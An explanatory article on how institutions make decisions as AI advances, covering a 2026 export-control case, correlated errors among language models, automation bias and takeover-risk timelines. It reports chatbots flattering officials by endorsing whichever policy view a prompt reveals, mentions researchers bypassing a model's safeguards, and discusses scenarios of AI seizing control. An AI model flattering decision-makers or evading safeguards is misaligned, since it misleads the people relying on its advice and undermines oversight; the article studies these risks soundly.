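# Institutional decision-making during the transition to advanced AI

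## What institutional decision-making is and why AI bears on it

Institutional decision-making is the process by which bodies such as ministries, companies and treaty organisations make binding or influential decisions through set roles and procedures. The press and public opinion have plenty of influence but no such roles, so the term excludes them. Much of the process happens before anyone votes or signs anything, when staff decide what deserves attention, whom to consult and which options to present to a minister or board.

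Institutions face a growing number of hard decisions about AI, and their officials and managers increasingly use AI to help them decide. Both trends should strengthen during the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work, including AI research.

### What makes a decision good

"A good decision" can mean that the people in charge followed a sound procedure by looking for evidence, listening to dissent and comparing alternatives. It can also mean that they believed true things about the world, or that they pursued aims that serve the people affected. A committee can follow a sound procedure and still get the facts wrong, or know the facts and pursue terrible aims.

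The US decision to invade Iraq in 2003 went wrong in more than one way. According to 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017), a short article from a non-profit that gives career advice, the intelligence community called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this to mean near certainty. The phrase could as easily have meant 70% or 80%. At 75%, there was a one in four chance that the premise of the war was false, and people could have noticed the missing number before the outcome was known. Some critics also suggest that the government had already decided to invade and that this influenced how intelligence was gathered, in which case better estimates might not have changed the decision.

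Making an institution more competent does not fix bad aims, and it can make them more harmful. A secret police force with better forecasts, for example, catches more dissidents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper on how to govern groups of AI agents, similarly argues that effective cooperation and reliable collective judgement do not ensure that a group serves desirable purposes, so someone still needs legitimate authority over its objectives. The paper uses political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules that settle who holds authority and rules that govern everyday dealings. A tool that improves everyday dealings does not settle who holds authority.

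Even a decision that is sound in all these respects can turn out badly, because institutions mostly choose between risks. Suppose a regulator approves ten products, each with a 10% chance of causing serious harm and with benefits large enough to justify that chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one product causes serious harm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The regulator will probably face an inquiry, even though all ten approvals may have been sound. Reckless decisions sometimes turn out well, and then nobody holds an inquiry. Decision quality therefore means how well people decided given the aims, information and time they had, whatever the outcome.

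### One decision, step by step

An institution has to notice a problem, understand it, generate options, choose, coordinate with others, act, and later correct its mistakes. Institutions skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the sequence helps identify where AI could help or do harm.

A case from June 2026 serves as an example for all of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The uses of AI imagined here are illustrations, not claims about what officials did.

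The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. AI could help an agency notice such findings early, since it can read far more incident reports than any staff could. *AI tools for strategic awareness*, from the research organisation Forethought, introduces designs for tools that would give people a more accurate picture of their situation. But AI also makes alarming reports easy to write, and an office that receives hundreds of plausible ones may spend its time on the wrong ones.

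To understand the report, officials had to know whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic maintains that it did not, because in its tests weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. AI tools could speed up a comparison like that, but officials could also use them in place of it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a single generative interface displacing peer review, second opinions and adversarial scrutiny. An official might ask a chatbot how serious the bypass is, get a fluent answer and never phone the specialist who would have disagreed.

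The government had options between doing nothing and cutting off every foreigner. It could have asked for a fix by a deadline, restricted only cybersecurity requests, or admitted vetted users first. An AI system can draft twenty such options in a minute, but there is a danger that every agency will consult the same system and get the same twenty. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study of research communities, found that AI's effect on collective inquiry depends on how communities adapt their norms to exploit its strengths and compensate for its limits. Simulated scientists differ greatly from a ministry, so this result is only a hint about where trouble might start.

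When it came to choosing, a forecasting system could have estimated the probability of serious misuse under each option, a kind of estimate that nobody made precise over Iraq. A sycophantic system, one that adjusts its answer to what the user seems to want, would have given a minister already inclined to act reasons to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), raise this risk for much more capable AI advisers. They add that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and ideological conformity, so there may be demand for AI that flatters them.

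The order also affected people outside the US government's authority, including foreign customers and their governments. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes automated negotiation tools that could use each party's private information while keeping it confidential. It also acknowledges that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. For example, a government and one favoured company might use them to agree terms that shut out rivals.

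The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Someone could have caught this problem by asking an AI system to look for ways the draft might have unintended effects. But when enforcement is automated, a badly drafted order takes effect everywhere before anyone can object.

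The correction took 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Forethought imagines software that traces the effects of each new piece of information through a knowledge database and highlights where strategy needs a rethink. An agency with such software might learn sooner that a test result had invalidated the premise of an order still in force, but only if someone had recorded that premise. If the reasoning took place in an unsaved chat, officials have nothing to check the new evidence against.

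### Judging a decision without hindsight

The reversal does not show that the order was a mistake. Officials may have held evidence that they never published, and a precaution that proves unnecessary can still have been reasonable. It is fairer to ask what people did at the time:

- What information did they have, or could they have obtained before they had to act? Anthropic ran its comparison with weaker models after the order, so the results count against the government only if its own experts could have run the same tests first.
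- Which options did they consider? An option that nobody raised is a worse sign than one that somebody raised and rejected for a reason.
- Did their speed fit the danger? Delay can cost as much as haste. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall Robert Kennedy's judgement on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.
- Did they disclose their reasons, and to whom? In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, although a later essay on the Harvard Law Review blog could quote the letter's wording.
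- Did they follow rules set in advance? President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month which, as *Why Washington moved to suspend access to Anthropic’s latest AI systems* describes it, created a system for reviewing advanced models before release. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) nonetheless quotes the criticism, from the writer Shakeel Hashim, that the directive of 12 June rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Where no rule exists, one can still ask whether there had been time to write one.

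These questions mostly test procedure, though the first also concerns beliefs. An institution could do well on all five while pursuing a bad aim, so judging its aims requires a separate argument.

### How the concern arose

This subject got its name from work in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Improving institutional decision-making*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Whittlestone (2017) argued that institutions still look much like those that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they must now prevent are several orders of magnitude larger. Moss, Clayton and Green later described an initiative to clarify the field and give funders and job-seekers firmer advice.

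The remedies in this early work relied on people. The later, revised version of 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions* covers forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability), structured techniques for group judgement, and reforms to how companies and governments run themselves. Forecasting had some of the better evidence. A team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. But 80,000 Hours admitted that it knew little about the extent to which better forecasts improve decisions inside large institutions.

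This work treated AI as a danger for institutions to manage. The use of AI as an aid came later. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* notes that the 2017 article predates generative AI and does not explore AI tools.

The emphasis changed in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and leave institutions very little time for choices that are hard to reverse. In the same paper, they recommended building AI forecasters, claim-checkers and policy advisers before that happens. Forethought wanted perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) to focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, including decision tools. 80,000 Hours was more cautious, suggesting a few hundred more people. It called the area immature and warned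 that such tools might advance dangerous capabilities or even enable a power grab. The disagreement is hard to settle from these writings because they contain arguments for building the tools but no trials of them in working institutions.

### Early or late, fast or slow

How urgent this is depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. On early timelines, AI systems take over AI research completely within a few years, while on late timelines that takes a decade or more. Takeoff speed is the rate at which capabilities grow once AI does most AI research, and it could be fast or slow on either timeline.

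An institution's AI timeline determines how long it has to prepare, and takeoff speed determines how long it has to react. In an example from its own planning, 80,000 Hours says it makes sense to help experienced professionals change fields if transformative AI will arrive very soon, whereas a few decades would leave time to train a new generation. A ministry faces a similar choice between patching its current procedures and rebuilding them, with the further disadvantage that governments tend to adopt AI later than companies do.

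The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* reports evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. It also finds possible ways around two limits on the loop's speed, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need.

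Official calendars have no such workaround unless somebody changes the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of this rule. A month's wait for a committee would be a nuisance in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the developer may have replaced the model under review before the committee meets.

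## Theory: how AI could improve or worsen collective decisions

A regulator whose committees meet too rarely to keep up with AI can meet more often or get more done between meetings. AI could help it get more done between meetings, but could also lead all its officials to make the same mistake at once. The arguments for both effects describe how they would arise under certain assumptions, but provide little information about their size in a real ministry.

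### Where AI could help

The simplest way AI could improve collective decisions is by reducing the work that analysis takes. If a study that once took a team three weeks takes an afternoon, an institution can study decisions it used to make on instinct, and redo the work when the facts change. This helps only if analysis was scarce, and often it was not. 80,000 Hours gives the example of institutions that had climate scientists' analysis but ignored it for decades. Checking analysis also has to become faster, along with writing it. If a department produces ten times as many papers for the same few senior readers, those readers will leave most of them unread or approve them unchecked.

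When AI makes analysis cheaper, institutions can also consider more options. Suppose each new option has a 5% chance of being much better than the current plan. The chance that at least one is much better is 14% if officials consider three options and 64% if they consider twenty. 80,000 Hours imagines negotiation tools doing this on a larger scale, testing a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. The percentages assume the options are independent, and considering twenty variations on one idea would help little more than considering one. Officials also have to recognise the good option. If their scores are unreliable, comparing more options makes it more likely that the top-scoring option won because of an error in its favour.

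AI might also help people oversee experts whose work they could not otherwise check. A regulator's board may have no engineers but still have to judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A board member could ask an AI system which claims lack evidence, what would follow if an assumption were false, and where other specialists would disagree. This works only if the AI and the expert tend to miss different problems and the board member can tell good criticism from bad.

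Some evidence casts doubt on both conditions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one language model instead of an answer key to mark other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong. A board that uses a mediocre AI system to check an excellent specialist's report could therefore underrate the report. If the specialist drafted it with a similar system, the board's system could also accept errors that the two systems share.

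A language model's rating of an argument can also depend on the source named in the prompt. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, describes small tests by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in which a model rated an argument for nuclear power. The model gave it 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from a likely opponent.

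### Advisers who make the same mistakes

The jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet (1785) formalizes the hope that several advisers will correct one another. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If these assumptions hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

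Take a minister with five independent advisers, each right 70% of the time. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8%

If a minister has five advisers who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 83.7% of the time. Now suppose that all five repeat the answer of the same AI model, which is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right only 70% of the time. If they all copy the model on the same half of the questions and think for themselves on the rest, the majority is right about 76.8% of the time, the average of the two figures. Even an unlimited number of advisers who copied the model on half of the questions would reach only 85%.

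Advisers can make the same errors without copying one another. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their votes still correlate if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. One can try to rescue the theorem by holding these common causes fixed, since the advisers' remaining errors may well be independent given what they have all read. But each adviser then has to be right more than half of the time given that reading, and this fails whenever the reading is misleading. If advisers are right only 40% of the time on such questions, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and the minister would do better to ask one of them. Shared reading may often be misleading on questions about a new technology, because most writing on the subject predates the technology.

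Language models are trained on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues compared over 350 of them, measuring how often two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

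Researchers often convert correlated errors among advisers into an effective number of independent advisers. If *n* advisers have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Adding advisers cannot raise this number above 1/*ρ*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found an error correlation of 0.39 and an effective number of 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

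That task is a hard test of agreement because the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators, on sentences that people often dispute. Some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent reading that differs from the majority's. The same standard favours humans in Kohli's comparison, where the effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.

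Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are still not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same quality would reach about 98%. Changing provider gave little protection, since errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding openly available models to a group of six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added models were less accurate, and the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that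 of the three frontier models on their own.

The pattern also appears in tasks closer to institutional work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models judging whether events had happened, and attributes many joint failures to ambiguous or misleading evidence. Letting the models discuss their answers sometimes made the results worse, because a model with the right answer could switch to another model's wrong one.

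In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. This measure exaggerates the overlap between forecasters because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also raise the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of small models making rough numerical estimates, and lists such mistakes among the possible causes, along with similar training text.

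These correlations harm an institution only if people adopt the models' errors. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, by comparing 179 crowd forecasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no more than its general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and practised forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. The US tariffs announced in April 2025 may be an example from government. Marsh recounts how observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Nobody can prove that officials got the formula from a chatbot, but if they did, checking it with a second chatbot would have confirmed it.

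A shared adviser can still be an improvement. One model that is right 90% of the time beats the five independent advisers who together reach 83.7%, even if everyone copies it. But if five agencies rely on that model, all five are wrong together on one question in ten, whereas five independent agencies of the same accuracy would all be wrong on one question in 100,000. The average agency is equally accurate in both cases, but when the shared model is wrong, no agency is left to notice the mistake. Rules that require different models, or a human judgement recorded before anyone consults AI, are meant to keep at least one agency able to notice. The figures from Hossain and colleagues suggest that buying models from several companies would not be enough.

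### Reviews that lag behind the technology

An institution can also fall behind while doing everything properly. If a quantity doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) during a review that takes *t* months. During a 12-month review, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. To limit growth to 3.3-fold at the faster rate, the institution would have to finish its review in just under seven months.

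Doubling times like these come from estimates of task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes about half of the time. Task length is a convenient measure of progress but an imperfect proxy for what regulators must track. Most of the tasks are self-contained and easy to score, often in software, while a regulator may care about fraud, biological weapons or hospital safety. A system that succeeds half of the time is far too unreliable for a hospital, but it may be good enough for a criminal who can try again. Harm also need not grow in proportion to task length. An eightfold increase might change nothing in one field and cross a dangerous threshold in another. The risk depends too on things that task length doesn't measure, such as how many people use a system, what safeguards it has and what equipment it can control.

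The calculation also assumes that all the work in a review goes out of date. If a regulator spends 12 months studying the flaws of one model, much of that work may be out of date by the end, but most of the work from 12 months spent on rules for reporting accidents should still be useful. AI can also shorten a review, but only the reading, testing and drafting. Hearings, consultations and votes take time because people need a chance to object.

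Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms employing people are subject to minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. If regulators fall further behind AI development, this difference gives firms another reason to replace staff, beyond any advantage in the quality of the work.

### Trust, flattery and dependence

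Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Marsh quotes research on policy evaluation that describes two forms of it. An evaluator may accept an AI system's finding and sideline contrary evidence from interviews or local experts, or may miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Less careful human review can cancel out an improvement in the technology. Suppose that a tool errs in 10% of cases and the official who reviews its work catches half of the errors, leaving 5%. A better tool errs in only 6% of cases, but the official has learned to trust it and now catches one error in ten, leaving 5.4%, so decisions get slightly worse. If the better tool erred in only 4% of cases, decisions would improve even with the same careless review. The harm arises only when the loss of vigilance outweighs the reduction in errors. The problem can compound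 in a hierarchy. A summary may pass from an analyst to a director to a minister without anyone examining its trade-offs, because each assumes that someone else has.

Sycophancy matters most for leaders, whose preferences are well known and whom few people contradict. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help a policy analyst answer two invented emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules. The other was from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right leader, and expressed concern about the burden on companies. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The model's reply to the first office said that the evidence supports strong regulation, and its reply to the second said that it supports caution, each with medium confidence. Marsh says that the pattern was not universal. Because the emails stated each office's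 view, the test also cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the opinion.

Colleagues may eventually notice if a human adviser tells each minister what they want to hear. A chatbot's flattery may be harder to notice because each minister sees only their own conversation. Flattery can also give different models' answers a common cause. A prime minister who explains the preferred policy to five models may get five endorsements that all result from the prompt. This risk depends on the leader revealing a preference and on nobody asking the question neutrally. An office could keep the leader's preference out of the prompts by having them written by staff who do not know it.

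Staff who check AI's answers need enough skill to judge them, and AI may reduce the supply of that skill. Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle in which firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, so they stop investing in the human ability to do it, which increases the need for AI to take over. This can begin before AI is good at the task. A ministry might hire fewer junior analysts, for example, and years later have too few senior ones who can spot a bad estimate. The argument depends on people learning to check work mainly by doing it themselves. That seems likely for budgeting or intelligence analysis, but an institution could also train checkers deliberately, as airlines train pilots for failures they rarely encounter.

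Loss of skill becomes more serious when someone else owns the tools. The British government built its own assistant, Redbox, which according to Marsh had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October it was winding the tool down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The change may well have saved money, but it also means that an outside company decides when the software changes and what it won't do. A foreign government can interfere too, as customers abroad learned in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models to comply with a US order. Such an outage is a temporary disruption for an agency that has kept its human skills, but an agency without them may be unable to work at all and will find it hard to refuse the supplier's next terms.

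### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, the systems have less need to look after people. People also lose some of their deliberate control, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has no force. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. The systems also affect one another, as when companies use wealth from automation to influence the rules on automation. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, and they argue that this loss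 could be permanent.

For states, the argument concerns taxes, force and law. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Human officials also use discretion when they apply laws. The closest precedent for a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. States could stop depending on their citizens without any official wanting that outcome, because each step can look sensible to an agency that wants to cut costs or fears that a rival state will automate first.

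AI could make a ministry faster, better informed and more consistent, and so improve its decisions by its own standards, while the interests it serves diverge from the public's.

The argument holds only if AI replaces people across most of the economy and the state, rather than just assisting them. It also assumes that states serve people more because they depend on them than because of constitutions, habits and elections. Evidence from oil states is mixed on this second point. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them. But Norway still needed human soldiers, judges and tax officials, and AI might replace those as well. Some of this replacement would be visible in labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed near 60% in the US for over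 a century, so a steep and lasting fall would support their account, and a stable share would count against its economic part.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the main objection to such scenarios, which is that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have also pushed back against technologies, argued over what they mean and fought over who controls them. A scenario in which society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition therefore leaves out much of what sociologists would expect. Jedlička thinks the largest disruptions may come early, from conflicts over where AI seems to be heading, and that these could redirect or reverse its adoption.

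Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, replying that people might fail to coordinate because the companies that gain from automation would also gain political and cultural influence, and because a state with automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Opposition has a good chance of changing the course of events if it forms while governments still need workers and soldiers, but may have very little chance if it forms afterwards. Jedlička's historical examples make early resistance plausible, but they do not establish that it would be strong enough, or that it would produce better decisions, since pushback can also take the form of panic or factional conflict. Both papers rely on mechanisms and analogies, and no test has yet distinguished between their claims.

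### Better tools in the wrong hands

Even if all the helpful mechanisms work and the harmful ones stay under control, people could use the tools for bad aims as easily as for good ones. For example, a small group planning to seize power could use them to forecast its opponents' moves and coordinate its own members.

80,000 Hours argues that people with truly malicious intentions are not that common, and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences or cannot find an agreement that would leave everyone better off. War is one of its examples. The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders often fight when all sides would lose less by settling, because they cannot share information credibly or commit themselves to a deal. If 80,000 Hours is right, tools that address these failures should prevent more harm than they cause.

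The reply is reasonable for most decisions, but one problem is that it counts harmful decisions instead of adding up the harm they do. Suppose 95 harmful decisions result from error and do one unit of damage each, while five are malicious and do 50 units each. Tools that prevent 40% of the damage from error save 38 units. If they also make the malicious decisions 20% more damaging, they add 50 units, so total harm rises by 12 even though 95% of the harmful decisions were honest mistakes. These numbers are invented, but if a successful coup or a war of conquest does vastly more damage than an ordinary blunder, the rarity of malice isn't enough to show that such tools reduce total harm.

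It also assumes that harm without malice is usually a mistake. 80,000 Hours counts companies that pollute rivers among the failures of understanding and coordination, but some of those companies knowingly harm people downstream. A better forecast will not change their minds, though a tool that helps the people downstream organise might, if they have access to it.

The case for these tools therefore also assumes that people have wide access to them. 80,000 Hours accepts that by default the most powerful will have better technology than everyone else, and it wants a deliberate effort to spread the tools widely. It also cites an argument by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that better coordination among a few can do harm even if coordination among everyone would be a great improvement.

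Finally, the reply's estimate of malice comes from a world in which harmful plans need many helpers. A would-be dictator today has to find officers willing to give the orders and soldiers willing to obey them, and this stops many attempts before anyone hears of them. If AI can replace those helpers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear for police and armies, the same small number of malicious people could do far more damage. Decision-support tools alone would not remove this check, since people would still make and carry out the decisions. Among such tools, 80,000 Hours considers those for fact-checking much safer to build than those for strategic planning or persuasion, and it advises anyone starting a project to get help weighing its misuse risks.

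## Theory: early and late arrival of advanced AI

The value of work on decision quality depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. Even a safe and useful decision tool can't help with decisions that people have already made. A ten-year programme of civil service reform will come too late for the first hard choices if AI takes over AI research next year. If AI takes twenty years to do so, a tool built around today's models will be obsolete by then.

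A less likely arrival date for advanced AI may deserve more effort than the most likely one, because the same work can matter much more in one scenario than in another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes true. It compares leverage across three scenarios, setting aside how likely each one is. Forethought published it as a rough research note for feedback and warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

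### Three dates for automated AI research

In the three scenarios, AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies very likely develops advanced AI first. Progress is very fast and comes mainly from software, so one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. By 2035, governments and companies have had a decade of practice with AI at least as good as today's, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead.

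Forethought expects takeoff to be slower the later it comes. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. The faster feedback loops will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely on software, which is the fastest. If improvements in AI are harder to find than people now expect, takeoff would also start later and proceed more slowly. The less time a ministry has to prepare, therefore, the less time it will probably have to react. A late takeoff would also give it more chance to use AI labour on the problems as they unfold.

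### Two ways to improve the future

Forethought divides the good that people can do into two kinds:

- **Takeover impact** is the reduction in the probability that AI systems seize control from humanity, multiplied by the value of a future in which they do not.
- **Trajectory impact** is the increase in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover.

A tool that helps a regulator spot a false safety claim mostly has takeover impact, while one that helps a parliament notice preparations for a coup mostly has trajectory impact.

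Comparing the impact of a takeover across scenarios requires an estimate of how good the future would be without one. Forethought assumes that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, and estimates the chance of reaching one by multiplying the four probabilities in the table. Each probability is conditional on avoiding the failures in the rows above it. Mia and Will made separate estimates, and the table gives Mia's first.

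| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as pandemics and great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
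| **Resulting value of the future** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is 1.29 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one by Mia's estimate, and 1.54 times by Will's. Forethought summarises this as 30–50% more. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

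Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately would pass this test, because few others would have time to help. Funders probably would not, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new staff are trained. Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, and that direct work is best suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part.

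Which scenario to plan for also depends on how likely each one is. Suppose an adviser at a regulator could cut takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one in the 2035 scenario. Her leverage in the 2027 scenario is 2 / 1.29, or 1.55, times as high on Mia's figures, and 1.30 times as high on Will's. She should still plan for 2035 if she thinks that scenario is more than 1.55 times as likely. By October 2026, less than 15 months remained until the end of 2027, so many people in her position would think 2035 was at least that much more likely.

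Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years for trajectory impact, because humanity is then more likely to avoid takeover and so to benefit. If a reform would make the future 5% better, and the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% on a short timeline and 90% on a long one, the expected gain is 3.5% and 4.5% respectively. These numbers are invented, and the advantage could disappear if the reform achieves less when it comes late. A late reform might achieve less because people worried about AI risk now have close contacts at the leading companies, and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers take over AI development.

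Better decision-making would usually both reduce the chance of takeover and improve the future without one, so it is hard to assign to one timeline. If *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, a measure that raises them by Δ*p* and Δ*V* adds Δ*p* × *V* + (*p* + Δ*p*) × Δ*V* to the expected value, *p* × *V*. The first term is largest in the 2027 or 2035 scenario, on Forethought's reasoning, and the second is probably largest in the 2045 one. A general improvement in government would therefore help on any timeline, though perhaps less on each than work aimed at that timeline alone.

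### How fragile the estimate is

Mia calculates the first row from her estimates for China and the US. In the 2027 scenario, she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage and assumes a 50% chance that this would lead to extreme concentration of power. She gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. In the 2035 scenario, the US coup risk falls to 10%, but China's chance of an advantage rises to 30%, so the total barely improves. Different estimates for either country would change these results.

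Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035, however, comes from the rows on values and on reflection rather than from the first row, and the note describes numbers in those two rows as "illegible guesses". Without them, Mia's three scenarios score 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71, and the advantage of 2035 over 2027 shrinks from about 30% to 4%. On Will's figures it shrinks to 6%. This simpler calculation may suit someone who cares more about avoiding disaster than about reaching the best possible future. They would have little reason to prefer the 2035 scenario unless their own work would achieve more in it.

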